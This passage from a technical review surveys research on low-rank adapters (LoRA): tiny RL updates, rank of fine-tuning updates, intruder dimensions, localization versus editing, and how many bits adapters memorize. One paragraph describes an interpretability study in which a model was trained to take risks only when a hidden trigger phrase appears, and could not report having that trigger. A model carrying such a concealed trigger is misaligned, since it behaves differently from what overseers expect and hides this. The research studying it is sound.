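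Smaller models needed more trained parameters. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training 16 parameters gave less than a third of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and with fewer than five they barely improved. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the model already knew how to solve the problems and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, so it's unclear whether such small updates would work on other tasks.

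They also suggest why RL needs fewer parameters than SFT. An SFT answer contains a method along with a particular wording and layout, and nothing marks which of these matter, so the model has to fit them all. RL repeatedly rewards features that lead to correct answers, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out over many samples. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this cause, because the SFT answers came from outside the model. Copying answers that the model might have written itself could take fewer parameters.

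*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence that a low-rank adapter can learn to imitate another model from little data when that model is close to the base model. The experiments used four pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained with RL. A rank-32 adapter on the base model's attention matrices learned to match the RL version's next-token probabilities on 100 problems. With the adapter, the base model equaled the RL version's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 in all four pairs. The paper concludes that the adapter captured everything RL had changed, but equal accuracy on two math tests can't establish that.

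*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to compress RL updates, because its mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems require an extremely short description of the update.

### How one direction can change many answers

An adapter this small can push the model toward something it can already do, but it can't contain answers to thousands of problems. The simplest way to push the model is to add the same vector to the residual stream every time.

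A rank-1 adapter adds b scaled by a · x, so it adds nearly the same vector for every input if a · x barely varies. Take a = (1, 0, −1) and b = (2, 1) from the earlier worked example. The inputs (3, 5, 1), (6, 0, 4) and (2.1, 9, 0) differ greatly, but a · x is 2, 2 and 2.1. The adapter adds (4, 2) for the first two inputs and (4.2, 2.1) for the third. A higher-rank adapter can also add nearly the same vector for every input.

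A fixed vector v can still have varied effects. If an adapter adds v to the stream just before the unembedding matrix, each token's score changes by the dot product of v with that token's unembedding vector (ignoring a rescaling step), so some scores rise and others fall. If the adapter adds v earlier, the effect of v on later layers can depend on what else is in the stream.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that several adapters work in roughly this way. The adapters had rank 64, modified only the MLPs, and had taught Gemma 3 12B to draw conclusions from scattered hints. In one task, the model learned to choose safe options over risky ones, or the reverse, and could describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it trained on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless code name and could later state what the function does.

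Because the adapters' outputs were almost parallel, the researchers averaged them and added the resulting vector to the original model in place of the adapter. In the function task, this reproduced the learned behavior in early layers, though less reliably than the adapter did. They also trained single vectors from scratch, and on the tasks that the adapters had generalized well on, these vectors did as well or better. When they passed the vector for safe choices through the unembedding matrix, the tokens with the highest scores included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Japanese. ("Clarinet" also made the top ten.)

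In the function task, the researchers added their trained vectors only at the code name rather than at every token. But even a constant vector can produce behavior that depends on the input. In another task, the model had to learn to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and always adding the same vector at the last token was enough to teach this. The researchers think the vector changes the query at that position so that attention picks up the trigger when it is present. When they restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working. Neither this model nor the version with an adapter passed the harder test of reporting that it had such a trigger.

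Repeated training runs on the same function produced vectors that pointed in different directions, so a behavior need not correspond to a unique direction in the model. A constant vector doesn't explain every low-rank adapter. In the adapters that Ward and colleagues trained on reasoning, a · x changed from token to token. Steering with a direction from one of these adapters had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal size of the activations, and at that strength the model was very prone to writing "Wait".

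### What rank full fine-tuning uses

Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes, even though a rank-1 adapter can be enough to change behavior. Accounting for 90% of a full fine-tuning update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. How surprising this is depends on how one measures rank.

Suppose a matrix has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 999 equal to 0.5. All of them exceed 1% of the largest, so the matrix has full rank by that count. Capturing 90% of the energy takes 861 directions. Yet the stable rank is only (100 + 249.75)/100, or about 3.5.

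Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found the same disagreement in real updates. Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instructions with answers and compared the update with pure noise, using the difference between two random initializations of the same model as the noise. The table gives each measure as a share of the maximum possible rank, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared energy shares. It weights strong directions more heavily than the 90% energy measure does, but less heavily than stable rank does.

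| Measure | SFT update | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The update looks almost like noise by the simple count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. In the 896-by-896 query matrices, the update's stable rank was about 29, compared with about 226 for noise. The strongest direction held an average of 4.2% of the update's energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy was spread across many weak directions. The update can therefore be called both high-rank and concentrated.

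Some of the tail may be an artifact of rounding. Developers usually release models with weights rounded to about 8 significant bits, which adds tiny changes in nearly every direction. In the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, only 3% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. Earlier reports, which Altaf cites, that RL updates have more than 99% of full rank may therefore overstate the rank.

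But the weaker directions in the tail can also affect performance. Altaf took the update that turned the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into its instruct version and kept only the strongest directions, up to the stable rank, which held 41% of the energy. Accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell by 4.2 points. Post-training had raised accuracy by only about 5 points on the full test, though each version was given a different prompt. Still, cutting down a finished update is a harsh test of low rank, because an adapter trained at low rank from the start can learn a different solution that fits within that rank.

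It is also hard to infer from an update's rank what the model has learned. Altaf trained the same model on Wikipedia articles and on computer code, and the updates had stable ranks of 9.3% and 9.4%, close to the 9.7% for training on instructions. Training on text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated update, at 4.2%. The result was similar for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs left the model with no preference to learn, and it picked the better answer in 51% of new pairs, compared with 65% when the labels were correct. The two updates had stable ranks of 5.5% and 5.3%.

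The rank of the full weights is even less informative than the rank of the update. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, making the noise as large as the model's real post-training update. An entropy-based measure of the weights' rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%.

### Intruder dimensions

Even when an adapter matches the accuracy of full fine-tuning, it usually changes the weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest singular vectors, while LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a singular vector of the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity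 to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

A vector can be new in this sense even though the original singular vectors span the whole space. For example, an even mixture of 4,096 of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 to each.

In Llama-2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors at ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models and a rank-2048 adapter trained on math had almost none. This fits the idea that intruders appear when training can change the weights in only a few directions.

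Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, turned this idea into a formula. From the singular values of the original matrix, they calculate a threshold θ that a new direction has to exceed to become an intruder. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of BA, the intruder should appear once the adapter's output is scaled by

s = θ / ((α/r)σ₁)

A value of s below 1 means the adapter has already crossed the threshold at its normal strength. Across 18 adapters, the formula predicted the crossing point to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Using one well-chosen value for all of an adapter's matrices would have been as accurate, but finding that value takes measurements the formula doesn't need. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, the formula also ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

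The formula also explains the lack of intruders after full fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread its energy over roughly 385 and 345 directions, respectively, by participation ratio. Its strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold.

Intruders make a model forget. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-256 adapter for math and shrank the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This undid a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and lowered accuracy on the math task by 0.1%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse.

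On a single task, LoRA still tended to forget less than full fine-tuning, even at equal accuracy. But it forgot more than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small older model, on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruders built up with every task, and the lowest-rank adapters forgot the most.

However, a higher rank does not reliably prevent intruders. Xie and Alanwar found that the share of matrices with intruders in Mistral-7B grew as they raised the rank, reaching 91% at rank 256, while an adapter of the same rank on OLMo 2 7B had none. Halving the learning rate for Mistral instead cut the share from 91% to 27%, reduced forgetting by about three-quarters, and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.6% to 68.8%.

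## Does an adapter's location show where a behavior is stored?

An adapter's location does not show where a behavior is stored. If training an adapter on a few matrices produces a behavior, changing those matrices is enough to produce it, but changing others might work just as well. Researchers can also copy trained weights into another model, or replace activations (the intermediate results of a computation) while a model runs. Each method tests something different, so the results can point to different parts of a model without contradicting one another.

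| Experiment | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training an adapter confined to some components | Changing these components is enough to produce the behavior | Whether changing others would work too |
| Transplanting trained weights | These weights carry the behavior into another model | Whether training could have used other weights |
| Patching activations | Part of the effect passes through this component | Whether training changed this component or an earlier one |

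### What each experiment can prove

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much training only part of a model reveals about where a behavior is stored. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. Following earlier work, they first found the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. They then trained rank-1 adapters on the output matrices, restricted to those 16 heads. This worked about as well as adapting every head, but 16 randomly chosen heads often did just as well, so the result is not strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were as effective on their own, and none of those five separated true answers from false ones well.

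Each adapter wrote only through the chosen heads, but the strength of its correction could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The result still shows that several places can be sufficient for the same behavior.

A transplant starts from a model that has already learned the behavior. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films, then ran the original models with some of the fine-tuned weights swapped in, choosing which weights to swap at each token. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those positions gave near-zero accuracy.

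This is stronger evidence than confined training, because it tests both which parts are sufficient for the behavior and which are necessary. But it applies only to the solution training happened to find. Weights trained together can depend on one another, so a part that fails in a transplant might still have learned the behavior if researchers had trained it alone.

Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another without changing the weights. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses a small example to explain why the direction matters. A head in the first layer passes on information about the word "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". To find what is sufficient to restore the behavior, researchers can start from a run with the wrong words and restore one activation at a time. Restoring the neuron brings back the behavior, but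 restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. To find what is necessary to maintain the behavior, they can start from the correct run and corrupt one activation at a time. In that direction, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behavior.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that successful patching doesn't rule out other routes to the same behavior. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the inner workings of models and judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports.

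### An attention adapter that works through the MLPs

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, give a clear case of an effect that passes through components training never touched. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 24 layers. All the MLP weights stayed frozen. They then disrupted the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and measured

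|p(t) − p′(t)|

where t is the adapted model's most probable next token, p its probability before the intervention and p′ its probability afterward. Across four datasets of English instructions, Chinese instructions, code and dialogue, MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention blocks for 41.6%. The MLP share varied only between 57.3% and 59.5%.

An attention adapter can activate neurons in frozen MLPs by changing the residual stream. Take a neuron with gate · x = −4 and up · x = 1. Its gate is nearly closed, and its activation is about −0.07. Suppose an attention adapter in the same layer or an earlier one adds a vector to the stream that raises gate · x to 4 and leaves up · x unchanged. The gate is now almost fully open, and the activation rises to about 3.93. The neuron adds its writing vector to the stream, scaled by this activation.

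However, the 58.4% figure is weak evidence about the adapter, because disrupting a block also removes what the block contributed before the adapter was trained. For three of the datasets, Zuo and colleagues report the MLP share in the model without an adapter, and it was already between 56.2% and 60.0%.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran the model with its adapter switched off, recorded each block's output, and put these outputs into the adapted run one at a time. This removes only the adapter's effect on that block. MLP blocks then accounted for 62.4% to 63.8% of the total, and a rank-16 adapter gave similar results. More of the adapter's measured effect therefore passed through the frozen MLPs than through attention. The two shares can overlap, though, because a change that passes through attention in one layer and an MLP in the next can count toward both.

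Zuo and colleagues also ranked the layers by their effect and compared the top seven for each dataset. Only the first three layers were in all four sets. For each pair of sets, an average of 39.5% of the layers in either set were in both. For two random sets of seven, the figure would be about 18%, so the top layers overlap more than chance would predict but still differ considerably between datasets.

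Some of this difference may be noise. When the researchers repeatedly selected layers with a related method, using a new sample of 30 inputs from the same data each time, the selections for this model overlapped by only 65%. The result is still a reason not to assume that the layers that matter for one task will matter for another. A layer can also rank highly without being a good place for an adapter, because the ranking measures what passes through the layer.

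### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known warning on this question comes from research on editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where a fact seems to be stored with where an edit can change it. To locate facts, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", their model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" cut this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighboring layers at a time. The more the probability recovered, the more information about the fact those layers seemed to carry.

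The study changed facts with ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-1 change to the down matrix of one MLP. ROME calculates this change directly, whereas LoRA would learn it through training. The study tested whether edits worked better in the layers where tracing found each fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already got right.

The tracing results barely helped predict edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger trace there.

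ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, layer choice explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, which left plenty of room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

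They argue that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. An edit in another layer can override what those layers contribute. They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry the fact, not which weights are best to change. Their tests covered short English prompts and two older models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

Later studies partly support the warning. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, tracing results and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. How well tracing predicts where edits will work may therefore depend on the model.

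Tracing can also be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case where tracing did help edits generalize. Editing the traced layers scored 75.0% on a fine-grained test of generalization, against 70.9% for always editing the last three layers. But the traced layers scored lower, 17.4% against 19.8%, on a matching test of whether edits left other knowledge unchanged. The last layers are also a weak baseline, since Hase and colleagues had found that ROME worked worst in the last layer.

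### Does tracing help place an adapter?

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (AAAI 2026) applied causal tracing to adapters in *L2-LoRA*. They added noise to random tokens in math, code and commonsense problems, restored one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. In Llama-2-7B, restoring the lower layers had the largest effects. In versions fine-tuned on math or code, the effects shifted toward higher layers.

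They concluded that fine-tuning should protect the lower layers. Their method puts adapters on every layer but adds a penalty to the training loss,

η × (s₁‖ΔW₁‖² + … + s_L‖ΔW_L‖²)

where ΔW is the adapter's update in each layer, s is that layer's tracing score, and η sets the overall strength. A high score makes it costly to change a layer.

The method beat ordinary LoRA. After training on math, Llama-2-7B scored 65.3% on GSM8K with the penalty and 60.6% without it, and 18.1% on MATH with the penalty and 16.9% without it. The penalty also seemed to reduce forgetting. Training the older Llama-7B on commonsense problems lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 29.8% to 28.3% with the penalty and to 23.1% with ordinary LoRA. However, guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so the model showed little knowledge on the test even before this training.

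Tracing probably didn't produce the gains. To save computation, Zhang, Xie and Zhang replaced the measured scores with a fixed schedule in which the penalty was strong on the first third of the layers, decreased across the middle third and was weak on the rest. They didn't compare this with an equal penalty on all layers, which might have brought some of the same gains. The experiments support protecting lower layers in these models, but they don't show that tracing knowledge first is necessary.

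Their tests of training only some layers give more direct evidence about depth. Training only the two lowest layers left accuracy on AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, at 3.3%, while training only the two highest raised it to 13.4%. With six layers, the scores were 11.1% for the lowest and 17.2% for the highest. Tracing had found math knowledge in the lower layers of the original model, but training those layers worked less well, which fits the warning from Hase and colleagues.

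Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, found a similar mismatch in every ordinary transformer they tested with up to 14 billion weights. Skipping an early layer did the most damage, but fine-tuning made its largest changes in late layers. The pattern also appeared with full fine-tuning, so it isn't specific to LoRA. In two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, there was almost no relationship between how much damage skipping a layer did and how much fine-tuning changed it.

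Other attempts to choose layers from a model's internals have had mixed results:

- Zuo and colleagues chose layers by setting the output of each block in the untrained model to zero and measuring the effect. With 12 of 36 layers adapted, their choice reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.3, against 16.4 for random layers. Adapting all 36 layers gave 5.8. On commonsense tests, adapting about 30% of the layers beat adapting all of them by 1.2 to 2.2 points in four smaller models, but made almost no difference in models with 8 and 32 billion weights. They used one learning rate throughout, which may have suited the smaller adapters better.
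- *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) looked for the layers where a model loses access to medical knowledge when the question is in Arabic. Patching supplied one boundary, the first layer where copying in activations from the English version of a question closed most of the gap with English. The other boundary was the layer where the model's predictions for the two languages began to differ sharply. Together they defined five candidate ranges of layers, including the whole network, and each range had its own learning-rate search. The best range scored 62.1% on the main test, against 61.9% for an all-layer adapter with the same training objective, and led by 1.3 to 5.0 points on three other tests. These measurements supplied the boundaries, but performance on held-out questions decided which range to use.
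- *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) reports no benefit. On a scheduling task, adapters on eight layers chosen from the model's activations reached 39.8% accuracy, and adapters on eight random layers reached 40.7%.

Measuring a model's internals can therefore narrow down where to place an adapter, but finding the best placement requires training adapters in different places and comparing the results.

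### When a placement fails

A failed placement is even harder to interpret than a successful one, because an effective change may exist that the method didn't find. Wang and Veitch first added a fixed vector to the output of each random head, calculated from that head's activations on true and false answers. This often had no noticeable effect, which made the heads look irrelevant to truthfulness. When they trained the change instead, intervening on the same heads worked.

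An adapter can also fail because of a poor learning rate, so failure at one rate does not show that the component it modifies is irrelevant. In the memorization experiments described earlier, tripling the learning rate left an attention adapter unable to store anything. Someone who had tried only the higher rate might have concluded that attention layers cannot memorize.

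## Can an adapter add facts, and where must it sit?

A low-rank adapter can add facts to a language model, and it can usually store more of them when placed on the MLPs than on the attention layers. It doesn't have to be placed on the MLPs, though, since adapters on the query and value matrices alone can also change a model's factual answers. How well the model can use the new information depends heavily on the training data. An adapter that has learned to reproduce a document may not help much in answering questions about it.

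### Why MLPs seemed the natural place

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) gave researchers a reason to look for facts in the MLPs, which the paper calls feed-forward layers. It describes each neuron as an entry in a lookup table. The neuron's reading vector is the key, which responds to certain patterns in the text, and its writing vector is the value, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when the key matches. For example, a neuron that responds to mentions of the Eiffel Tower might write a vector that makes "Paris" more probable.

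*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used causal tracing to find evidence that the model recalls facts in middle-layer MLPs, at the last token of the subject's name. The paper also introduced ROME, the rank-1 editing method described earlier. In the lookup-table picture, ROME finds the key for a subject and attaches a new value to it. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same matrix has the same form. Its vector a can match the neurons that respond to the subject, and its vector b can write the new answer.

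Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor predictor of where an edit will work, so researchers have had to compare adapters in different places.

### Counting stored bits

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng measured storage with data that no model can predict. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, which they drew at random from a set of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. If the trained model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), the number of memorized bits is

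max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

Suppose the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2. Then log₂ p(x) is −64, and the sequence counts as 640 memorized bits. If the model only guesses, each token has a probability of 1/2,048 and the count is zero. On ordinary text, a model can improve its predictions by learning the language as well as by memorizing the examples, but on random tokens it can improve only by memorizing. The researchers added up the bits over all training sequences, repeated this for several dataset sizes, and took the largest total as the adapter's capacity.

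Their main experiments used a small model with 2.2 million parameters, which allowed very long training. The table shows averages over three runs.

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP adapter, rank 5 | 38,400 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Attention adapter, rank 8 | 36,864 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Adapter on both, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
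| Adapter on both, rank 1 | 12,288 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| Adapter on both, rank 16 | 196,608 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Full model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |

After 16,000 steps, the MLP adapter had stored 93% more per parameter than an attention adapter of nearly equal size. After the longest training, the gap was 51%. Part of the early gap therefore came from the attention adapter learning more slowly, and the total it stored was still rising faster when training ended.

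The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and an attention adapter of about the same size stored 0.53. These runs lasted only 16,000 steps, so longer training might have narrowed this gap too. The attention adapter was also very sensitive to the learning rate, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that other optimizer settings might help it.

An adapter can learn something and still score zero. Qwen was trained on ordinary language, so it assigns random tokens a lower probability, on average, than a uniform guess would. Before the adapter is trained, Qwen needs an average of 1,068 bits to encode a sequence that carries 704. The adapter has to remove these 364 extra bits before its score rises above zero.

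### Why MLP adapters store more

Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter affects the prediction more directly because it changes the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the next token. An attention adapter has to act through the attention weights and averages over earlier positions.

MLPs may also be better suited to new facts because they already hold the model's existing ones, but an experiment on a model with random weights counts against this as the full explanation. A rank-16 adapter on all of that model's matrices at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When the researchers added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

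With this correction, the attention adapter stored 2.30 bits per parameter on the random model after 64,000 steps, and the MLP adapter stored about 3. A model with random weights contains no facts, so the advantage of MLP adapters can't depend entirely on existing memories. But the gap was smaller than on the pretrained model, mainly because the attention adapter stored more on random weights. Pretraining seems to make attention harder to use for storing facts.

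A rank-16 adapter on all linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data. Few people who want to add facts to a model would need that much, so capacity is unlikely to limit them.

### Secrets that SFT stores and RL does not

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model for a task, and memorizing the examples is a side effect. To measure this, Tan and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to read details from invented personnel records. Each record was in the prompt, so the model did not need to memorize it. They then mixed in questions about secret codes that appeared in no prompt, which the model could answer only from what the adapter had stored.

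With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in eight-digit identifiers. It stored more of an identifier when the training data, which the model went through three times, repeated it. Of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit identifier, the adapter stored 4.5 if the identifier appeared once in the data and 23.8 if it appeared 16 times.

RL stored none of the secrets. The model generated eight answers to each prompt and received a reward for each correct one, but it never produced any of the eight-digit identifiers. It sometimes guessed a two-digit code. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of its 1,536 attempts were correct, too few for the model to learn the code. RL can reinforce an answer only if the model produces it, so it is a poor way to add facts that the model would not guess.

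The difference was smaller when the model already knew most of the answers. On three-digit addition, SFT and RL reached about the same accuracy. The SFT adapter stored roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the RL adapter stored 57. The earlier estimate of one bit per answer limits only what a reward reveals about unknown answers. RL also trains the model on the text of rewarded answers, so the model can memorize an answer it produces often. Both tasks were artificial and the model was small, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

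### Phone numbers and false facts

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested adapters on material closer to facts. One dataset paired invented names with phone numbers. The other, CounterFact, contained statements that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is in Italy." They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B at ranks from 2 to 1,024, on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of data.

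Higher-rank adapters stored more. At each rank, the model answered well up to a certain amount of data, and its performance dropped sharply beyond that. At lower ranks, the drop came with less data.

In Llama-3.1-8B, MLP-only adapters beat attention-only adapters at every setting tested, with ranks from 8 to 64 for phone numbers and from 2 to 64 for false facts. The comparison was at equal rank, which made the MLP adapters about twice as large, so some of their advantage may come from size.

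Adapters on the first 16 layers generally did better than adapters on the last 16, and with false facts they sometimes did better than adapters on all 32. By contrast, in the arithmetic experiments described earlier, training the highest layers worked better than training the lowest. One possible reason is that a new fact has to enter the stream early enough for later layers to look it up and move it to where the answer begins. Low-rank adapters on only part of the model were also less reliable, and some failed to learn the phone numbers. Back and colleagues adapted all layers in their main experiments.

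They also asked which rank makes the best use of its parameters, and defined efficiency as

T_max / N

where T_max is the largest amount of data, in tokens, that the adapter could learn to a set standard and N is its number of parameters. Efficiency peaked at low ranks, often around 4, and then fell. This seems to conflict with the finding by Tan and colleagues that bits per parameter rise with rank, at least up to rank 16.

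A rough calculation suggests that the two studies measured different limits. A rank-2 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 5.2 million parameters, which could hold about 10 million bits at 2 bits each. The largest dataset had 20,000 tokens, which would contain only 340,000 bits even if each token were chosen at random from the model's whole vocabulary. The low-rank adapters therefore had trouble long before they reached their estimated capacity.

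Training length may have been the limit. Every run had 1,500 steps of eight examples, so a larger dataset meant fewer repetitions of each fact, and the experiment with secret codes shows how much repetition matters. The efficiency measure also disadvantages high ranks. Every adapter that can learn all 20,000 tokens has the same T_max, so a larger one automatically appears less efficient.

The same issue affects a comparison between one large adapter and several small ones. Back and colleagues split 64,000 tokens of phone numbers among eight rank-4 adapters and always activated the one with the answer. These adapters kept high accuracy, while a single rank-32 adapter with the same total number of parameters did not. But if each small adapter was trained for the usual 1,500 steps, the eight together received eight times as much training as the single adapter.

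### Whole documents

*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* reports a similar ranking of placements for longer texts. The researchers used DoRA, a LoRA variant, at rank 16 to train a separate adapter for each of 20 stories and 20 patient records, using Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models then answered questions about each document with all, some or none of its text available. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer.

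When no text was available, the adapters raised the score by about 0.13 on the stories and by 0.15 to 0.21 on the patient records. Attention-only adapters scored between 0.02 and 0.09 lower than MLP-only adapters. The upper end of this range is large because the MLP-only adapters scored only a little above 0.2. As in the study by Back and colleagues, a difference in adapter size may explain part of this gap.

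The adapters added little when most of the text was available. They usually helped most when the original model processed the document and the adapter was active only while the model wrote its answer. This suggests that an adapter that has learned to answer questions about a text does little to help the model process it.

In *Where Should a Document Live*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on the MLP matrices of Qwen3-8B, one for each document, and tested them on five sets of questions about the documents. The model's average score was 24.9 without the document, 59.8 after full fine-tuning, 64.5 with the adapter and 73.6 with the document in its prompt. The adapter provided about four-fifths of the benefit of having the text in the prompt.

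The researchers then tested the adapted models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. The LoRA adapters preserved the original performance at every rank, but full fine-tuning reduced it severely. A third method inserted small new networks into each layer. The study calls these "MLP adapters", but they are separate modules and, unlike LoRA, do not modify the model's own MLP matrices. Narrow modules did little harm, but the widest ones lowered the GSM8K score from about 92 to about 60.

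Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found that LoRA damaged a model's general abilities less than inserted modules with the same number of parameters, and they conclude that low rank protects those abilities. But the inserted modules also differ from LoRA in other ways, including where they act and how they transform the stream, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

Low rank also did not prevent damage in the hybrid model described earlier, where a rank-16 MLP adapter trained on conversations halved the GSM8K score. The result here may be better because Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues trained each adapter to match the probabilities that Qwen3-8B itself produces with the document in its prompt. Matching the model's own outputs requires less change to its other behavior.

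Adapters for different documents did not combine well. On FinQA, which asks for calculations from company reports, accuracy was 34.5% when the system retrieved one piece of text and loaded the matching adapter. It fell to 4.9% when the system retrieved three and averaged their adapters. Averaging three adapters cuts each one to a third of its strength, but more elaborate merging methods did not help much. A higher rank made almost no difference. One adapter trained on all the documents together reached 13.0%, which was better than averaging but still far worse than using the matching adapter alone.

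### Changing a fact through attention alone

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, changed facts without adapting the MLPs. They put rank-20 adapters on only the query and value matrices of four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Each update replaced a true fact with a false one, such as making Lyon the capital of France. They trained each update on 150 questions about the new fact, 400 about distant true facts and 100 from other subjects.

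An update counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the other candidates on a list. The study does not report how often the updates succeeded, so it gives only indirect evidence that attention adapters can reliably add a chosen fact. It gives much stronger evidence that they can change factual answers, because the updates changed many answers they should have left alone.

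Zhang and colleagues tested models on facts that they had answered correctly before the update and that were linked to the updated fact through shared people, places or organizations. After the update, the models got 36% of these facts wrong, ranging from 21% for Gemma-4-31B-it to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. An answer was more likely to change if many other facts had the same answer, such as a large country. The researchers describe this as errors spreading from one fact to its neighbors.

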